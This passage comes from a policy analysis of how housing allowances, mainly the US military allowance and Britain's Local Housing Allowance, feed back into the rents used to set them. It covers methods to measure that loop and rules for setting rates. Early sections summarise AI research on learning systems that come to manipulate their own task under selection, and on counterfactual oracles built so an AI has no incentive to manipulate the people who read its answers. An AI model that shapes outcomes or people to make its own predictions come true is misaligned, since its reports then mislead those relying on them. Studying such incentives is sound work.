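Besides refitting a model, officials also decide which models to keep, and this can bring the incentive back. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this idea with a task that resembles the bunching example. A program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the intended answer was zero for both. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one, the other would have no randomness at the next step. The program could therefore accept a larger error now in return for an easier task later.

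The programs passed the test under ordinary training, and their predictions stayed where they should. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the high prediction. They didn't have to plan this, because selection kept the programs that happened to have made their own task easier.

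This happened even when selection took place after every step, which seems too soon for a later benefit to count. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because a program that makes the high prediction now probably also made it one step ago, so it is already getting the benefit. In a related test without any selection between copies, a common learning method, Q-learning, made the same kind of mistake in three of five runs.

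The researchers also simulated a news service that recommended articles. Population-based training made the recommendations accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests more. The extra change appeared only among models that were right more than 60 per cent of the time. Among less accurate models, population-based training changed users' interests less than ordinary training did.

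A housing agency could create similar pressure by comparing models on their accuracy in use. Suppose it tests several versions in identical towns, all with the bunching described above. Each version refits to the measured rent every year and then adds its own fixed amount. The version that adds nothing settles at $1,500 and has an error of 10,000. The version that adds $20 settles at $1,550 and has an error of 9,600. If the agency keeps the most accurate version, it will choose one with a built-in $20 mistake, even though no version takes its own influence on rents into account.

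The strength of this pressure depends on how many rents the agency can compare. If rents were independent and roughly bell-shaped, it would need about 10,000 for each version to reliably distinguish an error of 9,600 from one of 10,000. The military survey's local samples are far smaller than that, so the result in any one town would be mostly luck. Across all 300 areas, the survey would include at least 54,000 homes if it met its targets, enough to detect the difference in a single year. Yearly refitting is therefore a good defence if the agency sticks to one method, but a weaker one if it keeps choosing between methods on a national scale.

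In the study that Congress ordered, a version that adds $20 should look less accurate, because rates that nobody pays can't make rents bunch. The incentive to add $20 would appear only if the department later paid the rates and kept selecting models by their accuracy.

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which rotates the programs between copies of the environment so that one program's manipulation benefits the next program. It brought the unwanted behaviour close to normal levels in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation. A housing agency using this method would have to score each model in towns where a different model had set the rate. Moving each model to a different group of towns every January would not be enough if asking rents had already bunched by the time the military survey starts in March, because the model that caused the bunching would still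 get the credit.

### Accurate forecasts with little value

A stable forecast can be right on average and still be nearly useless. In Perdomo's example of an event that reacts to its forecast, randomly mixing forecasts of about 50 per cent is right on average but has a squared error of about 0.25, when the highest possible error is about 0.25 and the lowest is 0.01.

Perdomo's mixed forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, but standard checks would not expose this weakness. The forecasts match outcomes on average, even when different forecasts are checked separately. The outcomes look as if they had been drawn from the published probabilities, so an observer could easily conclude that the forecasts were excellent and had no influence.

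Perdomo takes this as a reason for forecasters to steer events instead of merely matching them. But the score can't be used to choose a direction, because forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent share the lowest error, although one makes the event rare and the other makes it almost certain. If the event were an eviction, the tenant would be much better off with the first forecast.

Privatised military housing has the same problem. Where the contract ties the rent to the allowance, any allowance predicts the rent perfectly, so more data or a more powerful model would not help determine which amount was right.

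### The rent had the rate not changed

Predicting the base rent removes the model's influence from its own target. Krueger and colleagues describe a well-known medical example of why this matters. A model trained on hospital records rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk from pneumonia than other patients. The asthma patients had done better because doctors treated them more aggressively, so a hospital that gave them less care because of the prediction would have endangered them. The hospital needed to know what would happen to these patients under a different treatment, just as a housing agency needs to know what rents would be under a different payment.

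The closest design in AI safety research is the counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. An oracle in this sense is an AI that does nothing except answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke worried that a very capable one could manipulate people through its answers, so they changed how it earns its reward:

1. The oracle produces an answer.
2. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
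3. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward.

The oracle can be rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by predicting what will happen in that case. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains this in terms of cause and effect. What happens when people read the answer doesn't affect the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it. The design is meant to restrain even highly capable planners, but it also works for simple programs.

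Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If the prediction stayed hidden, the company earned a fixed profit. If people read it, the company earned 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company with a fixed profit of 6 therefore earned 7.8 when people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, because it was predicting what each company would earn if the prediction stayed hidden.

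Refitting to the published results would instead have raised the forecast for that company from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.9, and finally to 10.5, where forecast and profit agree. A predictor could go through these steps internally without waiting for real results. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a machine that keeps revising its forecast until the forecast would still come true after publication. The machine needs to make its forecasts consistent, but it doesn't need to be aware of itself or want anything.

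A housing agency would hide an answer by calculating a new rate for some towns without paying it. The section 624 study does this in every area the Secretary chooses. But Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against then putting the same question to a second oracle and reading its answer, because the first oracle would learn to predict a world that the second had influenced. The department's existing survey is such a second oracle, because it will produce new rates each January throughout the study. A model trained on the resulting rents will therefore learn what landlords charge under those rates, not under an unchanged rate.

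Britain's freeze has accidentally come closer to a real test, because rents since April 2024 show what landlords charge while the rate is fixed. But it has also left tenants with larger shortfalls. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) suggests a version of the oracle in which the unread answers occur only inside the AI's own planning model. Nobody would have to withhold a real payment, but the result would be only as good as the model's predictions of how landlords respond.

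The agency also has to decide which past rate changes the model should exclude when it predicts rents. In the earlier town with a k of 0.6 and a standing error of $50, the third recalculation set the rate at $1,598, and rents then averaged about $1,559. If the rate had stayed at the previous year's $1,580, they would have averaged $1,548, and if it had never moved, they would have averaged $1,500. Excluding only the latest change would leave most of the accumulated error in place, but excluding every change means reconstructing a market that may no longer exist, since landlords may have built or sold homes because of the payments.

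### Rents beyond the payment's reach

The agency could use rents that the payment doesn't affect instead of estimating how landlords respond to it. It might price the same type of home in similar towns without a military base, or measure how quickly rents grow there and apply that growth to its own rate. HUD similarly uses regional averages for small places, though these include areas with voucher holders. Anyone can check a model built this way against real leases.

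A similar but separate market is hard to find. A neighbouring town shares the local economy, but civilians may move there when the allowance pushes up rents near the base. If that effect were small, the protection would still be substantial. For example, if each extra dollar of allowance raised the neighbouring town's rents by 10 cents, a standing error of $50 would settle at about $56, compared with $125 at a k of 0.6.

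A more distant town avoids the spillover, but its rents may grow at a different rate. Suppose rents there grow by 3 per cent a year while rents near the base grow by 4 per cent because a factory has opened. A rate that starts at $1,500 and follows the distant town's rents will be $86 too low after five years. The calculation will not correct this, because the agency has stopped using local rents. If the agency uses them again to explain the gap, it will have to separate the factory's effect from the allowance's, which is the problem it was trying to avoid. On an island such as Oahu, there may be no comparable market.

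### Aiming at homes instead of rents

The first three targets are all rents, but a housing programme exists to get people into homes. An agency could instead ask a model to estimate how many recipients could rent an adequate home at each possible rate and what that rate would cost the public.

Suppose each of 1,000 recipients has one adequate home within reach of work. The rents for these homes are spread evenly from $1,300 to $1,700, so a rate of $1,500 is enough for 500 recipients. The agency is considering raising the rate to $1,600, which would cost an extra $100,000 a month if recipients get the full amount in cash. In the table, each rent rises by k dollars for every extra dollar of payment.

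| Loop gain | Recipients who can afford the home at $1,600 | Monthly cost for each additional recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | $400 |
| 0.1 | 725 | $444 |
| 0.6 | 600 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 500 | No one gains |

The payment's effect on rents is now one of the costs of helping people through higher payments, rather than an error the agency has to remove from its data. If the effect is strong, the agency might decide to spend the money on building homes instead. The agency still has to estimate the effect, because a model that ignored it would predict 250 more people helped in every row.

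A programme with a direct goal is meant to change what happens. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision-warning system, which changes its own data for the better whenever a driver brakes in response. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. Each student who graduates as a result makes the original prediction look worse, so an agency that judged such a system by its accuracy would penalise it for succeeding.

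A direct goal can also be gamed. If a voucher agency counted only families who had signed a lease, it would leave out the one in three who fail to find a home in time, and its success rate would look perfect however low the payment was. The simulated news service had a similar weakness, because users who disliked the articles left until usually only one type of user remained. To avoid this, the agency would have to count everyone entitled to help, including people who gave up.

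It would also have to decide whose housing matters most. A model that maximised the number of people housed for a given budget would favour cheap towns and might leave almost nobody able to rent in San Diego. Officials could prevent this by setting a minimum share for each area and rank. They would also have to define an adequate home themselves, as CNA argued, because a model that could change the definition could easily improve its score by doing so.

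### The two tests in section 624

Section 624, as AGORA reproduces it, sets two tests for a proposed rate, and they correspond to different prediction targets. The first, that the rate reflect local housing prices, seems to mean predicting the rents in leases and listings. The second, that the rate be sufficient for military families, is close to a direct goal, but it doesn't specify a budget or how many families must be able to find a home.

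In the example with 1,000 recipients, a rate of $1,500 equals both the average and the median rent, so it reflects prices well. It is also too low for half the recipients. Suppose the department decided that "sufficient" meant enough for three-quarters of them:

| Loop gain | Rate needed | Average rent at that rate | Rate minus average rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,600 | $1,500 | $100 |
| 0.1 | $1,611 | $1,511 | $100 |
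| 0.6 | $1,750 | $1,650 | $100 |

In every row, a sufficient rate is $100 above the average rent and would fail a strict version of the first test. The gap is still $100 even where the department has to raise the allowance by $250 to reach a sufficient rate. A contractor who reported only the gap between each proposed rate and market rents would therefore hide most of the difference in cost.

The tests can also conflict in a town where past payments have raised rents. If a rate of $1,625 has pushed the average rent from $1,500 to $1,575, a rate of $1,500 reflects what homes would cost without that increase. But a family signing a lease next month will find homes at around $1,575. The lower rate would be enough only if landlords reduced their rents, and families would have to cover the difference while they waited. A rate of $1,575 would match current prices and protect those families, but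 it would keep part of the old error for another year.

These conflicts matter less where adequate homes are plentiful near the median rent and the loop is weak. With a k of 0.1, which is plausible for the domestic allowance, a standing error of $50 would raise the measured rent only about $6 above the base rent. Raising the share of families who should be able to afford a home from half to three-quarters would add $111 to the rate in the example. For most bases, then, the definition of "sufficient" probably affects the allowance more than the choice between observed rents and the base rent.

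The second test could also mislead because it covers only families "who reside in such MHA", the military housing area in question. A family that moved out because it couldn't afford the area would no longer count, so a rate could appear sufficient partly because it was too low for some families to stay. The study's review of commuting could reveal some of these families if the contractor includes members who work at the base but live outside the area.

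## Detecting the loop and measuring its strength

Nobody has published an estimate of the loop gain, k, for the military housing allowance. An agency can largely ignore the loop if k is 0.1 but not if it is 0.6, and the usual checks on a model's accuracy would not distinguish between the two cases.

### Checks that miss the loop

Testing a model on data kept back when fitting it, as analysts usually do, can miss the loop because landlords signed all the leases under the same payment rate. An analyst might fit the model to 80 per cent of a town's leases and test it on the rest. If the rate has added $75 to the average rent, both sets of leases include the $75, and a model that reproduces it will score well. Once the rate has settled, testing on the next year's leases does not help, because they include the same $75. An analyst who compares the rate with the rents charged under it will see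 only a fraction, 1 − k, of the gap between the rate and the base rent.

Watching the data for sudden changes doesn't solve the problem either. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish shifts caused by a model from shifts with outside causes, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients. A program that compares this year's rents with last year's could detect both kinds without telling them apart.

According to the text on AGORA, the existing rates stay in force throughout the section 624 study, so its shadow test can't measure how rents would respond to a new model.

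Suppose the town with a k of 0.6 has settled at a rate of $1,625, with an average rent of $1,575 and a base rent of $1,500. One new model's rate is $1,575 and another's is $1,500. In the shadow test, the first has no error and the second looks $75 too low, so the first would be chosen. But if the department paid $1,575, and landlords cut rents as readily as they raise them, the average rent would fall to $1,545 and the first model's rate would be $30 too high. If it paid $1,500, rents would eventually match the rate, so the second model is the better choice.

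*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows how large this kind of error can be. When predictions affect outcomes linearly, a model's extra error under new predictions grows with the strength of the feedback and with the distance between the old and new predictions. In the example, a $50 rate change and a k of 0.6 produce the $30 error. With a k of 0.1, the error would be only $5. A shadow test is therefore most reliable when the proposed rates are close to the existing ones, which is also when adopting them would make the least difference.

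The section 624 study could still look for the loop in another way, although Congress did not ask for this. The existing allowance will change each January, and the contractor must have access to local rent data, so the contractor could examine how rents respond to those changes.

### Two explanations for the same rents

Even a long record of rates and rents may not reveal k, because officials calculate the rates from the rents. Suppose a typical home rents for $1,000 inland and $2,000 on the coast, and the payment rate in each place equals the rent. Tenants may be willing to pay $1,000 more to live by the sea, with the payment having no effect on rents. Or they may be willing to pay only $400 more, and the other $600 comes from the higher payment rate, with each extra dollar of payment adding 60 cents to the rent.

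Both explanations fit the data perfectly. They differ only in what would happen if the coastal rate changed while everything else about the coast stayed the same. If officials always apply the same formula to the same facts, there is no record of that happening.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove that this problem is general. When a fixed rule turns known facts into a prediction, data gathered under the rule can't show the prediction's own effect unless there is some further structure to exploit. They identify three situations in which the data can show it:

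- **The predictions are partly random.** Two identical towns then sometimes get different rates.
- **The rule is more complicated than the market.** If rents fell in a straight line with distance from the sea but the rates followed a curve, any matching curve in the rents would have to come from the payment.
- **The predictions come in steps.** Two nearly identical towns on either side of a threshold then get different rates.

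The second situation is a risky basis for studying rents. A machine-learning model may be complicated because the housing market is complicated, and in that case a curve in the rents doesn't show that the payment caused it. The step method is safer, but unless the payment has the same effect everywhere, its estimate is reliable only for places near the threshold.

To test these ideas, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang added an invented feedback effect to census data on incomes, then gave a new model the earlier predictions as an extra input. This made its forecasts more reliable under a different prediction rule when any of the three conditions held, but less reliable when none did. Perdomo and colleagues applied the same approach to Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts. If the warnings led to useful help, a high predicted risk should have reduced a student's chance of dropping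 out.

The method works only if someone keeps the predictions. The department publishes its final allowance rates, but a researcher would also need each survey median before smoothing to distinguish market changes from officials' adjustments.

### Setting some rates at random

Varying the payment at random gives the clearest evidence of whether it affects rents. If a computer randomly picks which areas get an extra $100, those areas should not differ systematically from the rest, so a later difference in rents must be due to the payment or luck.

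The best field measurements of this kind come from search engines. In *Performative Power* (2022), Hardt and colleagues proposed measuring a company's influence as the largest average change it could cause in people's data by acting differently. In the hypothetical town, the data would be rents, and raising the payment rate by $100 would change them by $20 on average. Testing one action gives only a minimum for the company's influence, since another action might have a larger effect. Using an earlier study of search advertising, Hardt and colleagues calculated that an advertisement got 0.0048 more clicks per appearance in the top position than in the second, an increase of 21 per cent.

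For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) then ran their own experiment. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that chose at random how to arrange the results of each search, and the experiment covered about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42 per cent on average, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. A lower position combined with advertisements or shopping boxes reduced clicks by 66 per cent.

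They also sketched how to use these figures to estimate the share of a website's traffic that Google controls. Suppose Google supplies 80 per cent of a shopping site's visits from search engines, and 70 per cent of those visits occur when the site is one of the top two results. If Google can divert about 53 per cent of the clicks in those positions, it controls 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 per cent, of the site's search traffic. The loop gain is calculated in a similar way, by multiplying the effect on recipients' rents by their share of the data.

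The search experiment relied on the assumption that rearranging one search would not affect what people did in another. That assumption fails for homes in the same town, because their landlords compete for the same tenants. If half of a town's service members got an extra $200 and outbid their neighbours, rents could rise for both halves, and comparing them would miss much of the effect. Researchers would therefore have to randomise whole housing areas, and the military has only about 300 of them, compared with the 57,000 searches in the search experiment.

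### How many areas a test would need

A test's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent. Suppose the department divides some areas into two random groups and pays one group $200 a month more than the other, which is about 8 per cent of the average allowance. Rents will also change for many other reasons. Assume that these other changes have a standard deviation of $60, so that about two-thirds of areas are within $60 of the average change. The number of areas needed in each group is:

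areas per group = 2 × (2.8 × 60 / (200 × k))²

The 2.8 allows for a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. With a k of 0.15, the extra payment would add $30 to the measured rent, and the test would need 63 areas per group. The table shows the smallest k that tests of different sizes could reliably detect.

| Total number of areas | If other rent changes vary by $60 | If they vary by $30 |
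|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 126 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 300 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Section 624 sets a minimum of fifteen areas. Even if the department varied the rates in all 300, it could only just detect a k of 0.1, a plausible value for the domestic allowance.

A small test could still reveal a dangerous loop. If k were 0.6, a 15-area test would have a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting it. But officials might treat a failure to find an effect as proof that there was none. If the test gave an estimate of 0.05, the margin of error would run from about −0.25 to 0.35, which includes both a harmless loop and one strong enough to matter.

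The $60 is an assumption, and the department's survey data might show more or less variation. Studies of housing vouchers give some idea of the precision real data allow. Judging by its standard errors, Collinson and Ganong's comparison of 12,333 combinations of county and home size could reliably detect effects as small as about 8 cents per dollar. For their study of the 39 metropolitan areas where HUD raised its rates, the smallest detectable effect was about 30 cents. Both studies looked at voucher holders' own rents. An effect on measured rent would be harder to detect, because that measure also includes homes whose rents may not respond.

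Researchers could reduce the unexplained variation by following the same homes over time, or by pairing areas with similar past rent growth and raising the rate in one area in each pair. Halving the standard deviation of that variation would cut the number of areas needed by three-quarters.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the available number of cases. Their method assigns yes-or-no predictions at random while researchers are collecting data, before anyone has trained a model. If an outcome occurs in 50 per cent of cases after one prediction and 60 per cent after the other, their formula gives about 190 cases in each group. For a difference of one percentage point, it gives about 19,200. Tests of these sizes have only about an even chance of finding the effect, and an 80 per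 cent chance would take roughly twice as many cases. A housing agency could likewise measure the effect of its existing rates before it builds a new model.

An agency also needs to know k to judge how uncertain its rates are. An ordinary margin of error leaves out the mistakes carried over from earlier years. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, developed a way to calculate margins of error for models that change their own data. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in a paper with the same title, extended the method to more ways of training models.

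In the straight-line town, an analyst using only the current sample might calculate a margin of error meant to include the stable rate 95 per cent of the time. It would actually include that rate about 88 per cent of the time with a k of 0.6, and only about 61 per cent with a k of 0.9. Gao and colleagues also found in their simulations that ordinary margins could be much too narrow, even after repeated retraining. Their correction estimates how strongly the data respond from small changes to the policy, so it needs some of the same variation as a test of k.

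### Changes that nobody randomised

Governments sometimes change payment rates for reasons unrelated to local rents, and researchers can treat these changes as if random. HUD's 2005 correction is the best example. It corrected old errors but also reflected real rent growth between the 1990 and 2000 censuses, so Collinson and Ganong had to assume that this growth did not predict later changes in the housing market once they controlled for the old rates. Because local agencies set the actual ceilings, the study used only the part of each ceiling that HUD's revision predicted.

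The military survey may produce a similar experiment every year without the department having to change anyone's allowance. If the survey's samples just meet the department's target for accuracy, a typical error on a rent of $1,500 is about $75. Researchers could check whether rents later rose faster where the survey had been too high. If the errors were random and carried over fully into the rates, researchers could detect a k as small as about 0.13 with one year's data from 300 areas, and about 0.04 with ten years' data, assuming the same $60 of other variation.

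In practice, smoothing removes some of the errors, and staff choose the sample by judgement, so they may find more expensive homes where rents are already rising. Researchers would also need one dataset to identify the errors and another to measure later rent growth. If they used one commercial index for both, and it was $50 too low in the first year, the survey would look $50 too high. When the index recovered, the correction would look like rent growth, as if landlords had responded to the overpayment.

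According to GAO's *Military Housing* (2024), the department temporarily raised the allowance in 2022 in 28 areas where rental costs had risen by more than 20 per cent compared with the existing rate. The increase was automatic. Areas at 19 and 21 per cent should have been similar in other ways, so a difference in their later rents could reveal the effect of the payment. But few areas are likely to have been that close to the threshold, and the increase lasted only from October to December. A similar scheme in 2021 covered 56 areas but is less useful, because members had to apply with proof that their housing costs had already gone up.

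Researchers can also compare homes on either side of a border between rate areas. This works best for vouchers and Britain's Local Housing Allowance, because their rates depend on where the home is. The military allowance depends on where a member is stationed, so two members from the same base get the same rate even if they live on opposite sides of a border.

Border comparisons assume that rents on both sides would otherwise have followed the same trend and that the higher rate affects only one side. If recipients cross the border to use the higher rate, rents might rise by $15 on that side and fall by $5 on the other. The $20 gap would overstate the $15 increase.

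Researchers can also compare districts where recipients make up different shares of tenants, as CNA did on Oahu and near Fort Campbell. Suppose the allowance rises by $100, and average rents go up by $10 where half the tenants are service members and by $2 where a tenth are. If other tenants' rents don't respond, members' own rents rose by 20 cents per dollar of allowance in both places. Researchers could multiply this by members' share of the sampled homes to estimate k for a survey that uses the average rent.

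Researchers could also adapt GAO's county models, which cover 2013 to 2022, to test whether rents rise faster after an allowance increase in counties where service members make up a larger share of the population.

Asking rents can show whether landlords respond to the announcement of a new rate. The department released its 2026 rates three weeks before they took effect, so researchers could compare listings from just before and just after the release. They should focus on the part of the rate change that landlords did not expect. If local rents had grown by 5 per cent and the allowance rose by 9 per cent, the surprise would be roughly 4 percentage points. This method assumes that nothing else made rents change differently across areas in those weeks. It would also miss later increases, such as those during the busy summer moving season.

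To test whether landlords copy the rate, researchers can look for unusually many homes at exactly that rent. Round numbers are a poor test, because many landlords would ask for $1,500 anyway. A cluster at $1,473 that moved to $1,536 when the allowance did would be much stronger evidence. Because the allowance includes utilities, some clusters might appear slightly below the published rate.

Landlords can copy the rate only if they know it. Of the 68 local government officials near bases who answered a GAO survey, 30 were aware of the current allowance rates. The survey did not include landlords.

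Rent increases from home improvements can count towards k even though they are not pass-through. If a higher allowance leads landlords to install new kitchens, the department's survey will probably still record the higher rents. The table shows which methods can distinguish improvements from pass-through.

| Method | Main assumption | Does it separate pass-through from better housing? |
|---|---|---|
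| Random or staggered rate changes | One area's rate doesn't affect another area's rents | Only with data on individual homes |
| Formula revisions and survey errors | The changes are unrelated to future rent growth | Only with data on individual homes |
| Thresholds and borders | Places on either side are otherwise alike | Only with data on individual homes |
| Recipients' share of tenants | Rents would otherwise have grown at the same pace | Only with data on individual homes |
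| Asking rents around an announcement | Nothing else changed local rents at that moment | Mostly, if researchers follow the same listings, since landlords have little time to renovate |
| Clusters at the published rate | Rents would otherwise be spread smoothly | No |

### Varying the allowance without cutting it

The department can't pay random rates in the areas it chooses for the section 624 study, because the law requires it to pay existing rates there. Elsewhere, it must base the allowance on the cost of adequate housing, so Congress would probably have to authorise a trial that added random amounts to the allowance.

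Consent would also be difficult. People in the search experiment chose to install the extension, and the researchers did not store their searches. Service members could not easily opt out of a local allowance change, and their civilian neighbours might never hear of the trial. If each extra dollar of allowance added 10 cents to civilian rents, a $200 monthly increase would cost 10,000 civilian tenants a total of $200,000 a month.

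Cutting the allowance would be harder to defend. Some service members told GAO that they had gone into debt or commuted long distances to afford good housing. GAO also cites the department's principle that military pay should be fair and equitable. The department already pays unequal allowances after a rate falls, but it does so to protect members from losses.

The department could avoid cuts by paying only random increases on top of the normal rate. In 63 areas of average size, an extra $200 a month would go to about 210,000 members and cost roughly $500 million a year. In seven areas it would cost about $56 million, but the test could detect only a strong loop. It would be cheaper to bring forward increases the department already expected to make, drawing lots to decide which areas got them first. Changing the allowance early would need new legislation, and the comparison would end once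 every area had the increase.

A trial that only raised rates would not show how landlords respond to cuts. The department would also have to keep the trial from affecting later allowances. If k were 0.1, a $200 increase would add $20 to the next year's measured rent, so the department would need to subtract that amount or use rents from before the trial.

It could also test whether landlords respond to the published rate itself. Members in one group of areas would get an extra $200 in their housing allowance, while members in another group would get $200 as a separate bonus that did not appear in the published rates. Both groups would have the same extra money for rent. If rents rose more in the first group, landlords were probably using the published allowance to set rents.

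A survey of landlords would avoid changing anyone's pay. Researchers could describe the same hypothetical home to every landlord, tell a random half the local allowance, and ask all of them what rent they would charge. If knowing the allowance made no difference to their answers, landlords copying it would be a less likely cause of higher rents, though they might answer differently if they had a real home to fill.

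## Rules for running a rate that can move its own market

A good trial of the military allowance would take years, but the department has to set new rates every January. An agency in that position needs rules that work tolerably well whether the loop gain, k, is 0.1 or 0.6. Some remedies lower k, while others change how far an error pushes the rate from the base rent, or only how long the rate takes to move that far. A few save money mainly by leaving tenants to pay the difference.

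### Smoothing and outside anchors

An agency can smooth its rate by moving it only part of the way towards the new target each year. If it moves a fraction α (alpha) of the way, each recalculation multiplies the gap between the rate and its end point by:

1 − α(1 − k)

In the town with a base rent of $1,500, a k of 0.6 and a standing error of $50, the rate eventually settles at $1,625, which is $125 too high. If the agency adopts each new estimate in full, the gap between the rate and $1,625 shrinks to 0.6 of its size each year. If the agency moves only halfway to each new estimate, the gap shrinks to 0.8 of its size. After three recalculations the smoothed rate is $1,561 instead of $1,598, but it still ends up at $1,625. Smoothing also slows the recovery. If the agency corrects the error after the rate has settled, the smoothed rate is still $64 too high three years later, compared with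 $27 for the unsmoothed rate.

Smoothing works better against random errors. If each year's sample is typically off by $80 in either direction, moving the rate only halfway to each new estimate cuts the typical displacement from $100 to $67. But if base rents grow by $30 a year, the smoothed rate trails them by $150 instead of $75, and tenants have to pay the difference. Smoothing can't stabilize a loop with a k above 1, because the factor is above 1 whatever α is.

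An outside anchor does change where the rate settles. The agency gives a weight λ (lambda) to a rent index that the payment can't affect and the remaining weight to local rents. The payment then feeds back only through local rents, so the loop gain falls from k to (1 − λ)k. With λ at 0.5, the town's loop gain falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the $50 error eventually shifts the rate by about $71 instead of $125. If the error comes from the local survey, the weighting halves the error too, and the shift is only about $36. An anchor can also steady a market with a k of 1.2, since a λ of 0.5 cuts the loop gain to 0.6.

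The drawback appears when local rents rise for a real reason that the index doesn't reflect. The table compares the two effects of an anchor with half the weight.

| Loop gain | Displacement from a $50 error, no anchor | With the anchor | Shortfall after a real $60 local rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $56 | $53 | $32 |
| 0.6 | $125 | $71 | $43 |
| 0.9 | $500 | $91 | $55 |

When k is 0.1, which is plausible for the domestic military allowance, the anchor removes $3 of displacement but risks a $32 shortfall, so the department would be better off without it. When k is 0.6, the department would be better off with it. A commercial index for the same city would not work as an anchor, because it includes the rents that the payment has moved.

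An agency with a good estimate of k might prefer to subtract the payment's effect from the measured rent. A $50 mistake that officials add afterwards would then stay at $50, but a mistake in the survey would grow. If k is 0.6, the agency calculates the base rent as (M − 0.6P) / 0.4, and dividing by 0.4 immediately turns a $50 survey error into a $125 error.

### More frequent updates

If the department surveyed rents and set rates twice a year, but kept the six months between survey and payment, the data behind a rate would be 6 to 12 months old instead of 6 to 18. In the town with a k of 0.6 and base rents growing by $30 a year, the rate would trail rents by about $38 instead of $75.

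The feedback loop would also run twice as often. If landlords responded within six months, a persistent error would bring the rate within a dollar of $1,625 in five years instead of ten. Correcting the error would also take half as long, so frequent updates suit an agency that finds its mistakes quickly.

Moving the rate halfway twice a year combines the two methods. It gives a yearly factor of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, which is close to the 0.6 of a full annual adjustment, and the rate trails growing rents by the same $75. But random sampling errors typically displace the rate by $67 instead of $100, provided each survey uses a fresh sample. The budget is the obstacle because, according to CNA's study for the Department of Defense, the armed services would learn the cost of a mid-year increase only after building that year's budget, and might have to take the money from other programmes.

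### Caps and freezes

A cap on yearly increases delays an error much as smoothing does. If the town's rate could rise by no more than $15 a year, it would be $90 too high after six years and still rising toward $125. A cap would also limit justified increases. San Diego's rents rose by about a third between January 2020 and January 2023, but a 10 per cent cap would have held the increase in the allowance for an E5 with dependents there to about 11 per cent. A cap tied to national rent growth would be less restrictive in a general boom, and would prevent the rate from rising endlessly where k is 1 or more.

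A freeze stops market rents from affecting the next rate, but it can leave the rate far below rents. In Britain, the Local Housing Allowance was 14 per cent below the 30th percentile of rents in March 2020, four years into an earlier freeze. In September 2026 the Resolution Foundation expected the gap to reach a record 23 per cent the following month. It estimated the shortfall for a low-income family in a typical two-bedroom home at £158 a month.

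Most of the saving comes from tenants rather than landlords. Tenants bore around 90 per cent of the 2011 cut, according to research for the Department for Work and Pensions cited by the Resolution Foundation. At that rate, withholding £100 lowers rents by about £10 and leaves tenants £90 worse off. The share of low-income private renters whose allowance fell short of their rent was 67 per cent before the 2024 increase and 46 per cent a year later.

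The Resolution Foundation (2025) calculated that a working single parent in a typical area would lose £129 a month in real income by 2029–30 if the freeze continued. Councils pay for some of the consequences through temporary accommodation, on which they spent £2.8 billion in 2024/25. The NRLA, a landlords' association whose members would gain from an increase, compares that figure with an IFS estimate that restoring the allowance would cost £1.5 billion a year. Councils would save only part of the £2.8 billion, because people become homeless for many reasons.

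The effect on employment is less clear. In *Exploring the links between frozen Local Housing Allowance and employment*, a Citizens Advice briefing from October 2026, Ruddick-Trentmann, Ely and Walden argue that the freeze makes it harder for people to find work. In American neighbourhoods where voucher ceilings fell, Park found signs that tenants worked more to cover the higher cost. Both could be true, since a tenant may need more work and also be unable to afford a home near it.

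*Autumn budget 2026* (Geraghty, 2026) reported that the government kept the freeze in its October budget despite warnings that it would increase homelessness. When Franklin and Timms discussed the effect on older renters, Timms, a minister, pointed to emergency housing payments that councils in England can make. Those payments help some of the people a freeze hurts, but they don't bring the rate back to market rents. A short freeze could still be useful while an agency repairs a faulty survey, if the rules set its end date.

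### Increases that are hard to take back

The rule that protects US service members from a falling rate during a posting also makes a mistaken increase much more expensive than a mistaken cut.

Suppose 1,000 members serve three-year postings in one area, with arrivals and departures spread evenly over time. The department sets a rate that is off by $100 a month, then corrects it after a year.

| | Rate $100 too high | Rate $100 too low |
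|---|---|---|
| During the year of the error | $1.2 million overpaid | $0.2 million underpaid |
| After the correction | $1.8 million overpaid | Nothing |

The mistaken increase costs $3 million in total, 15 times as much as the mistaken cut saves. It may also keep rents up, because for up to three years landlords still have tenants with the old allowance. Some of those tenants could profit, since CNA notes that a protected member may be able to move or negotiate a cheaper lease when rents fall.

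CNA suggests that special increases in fast-rising markets might go only to new arrivals, who face current asking rents. In the example, this would cut the cost of the mistake from $3 million to $1.2 million, but members whose leases expired during their posting would get no help, even if their rents rose just as much. Another option is to pay an unusually large increase as a temporary supplement and make it permanent only if the next survey finds similar rents. If the loop is strong, that survey would need a correction for the supplement's own effect on rents.

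### Smaller areas and rent checks

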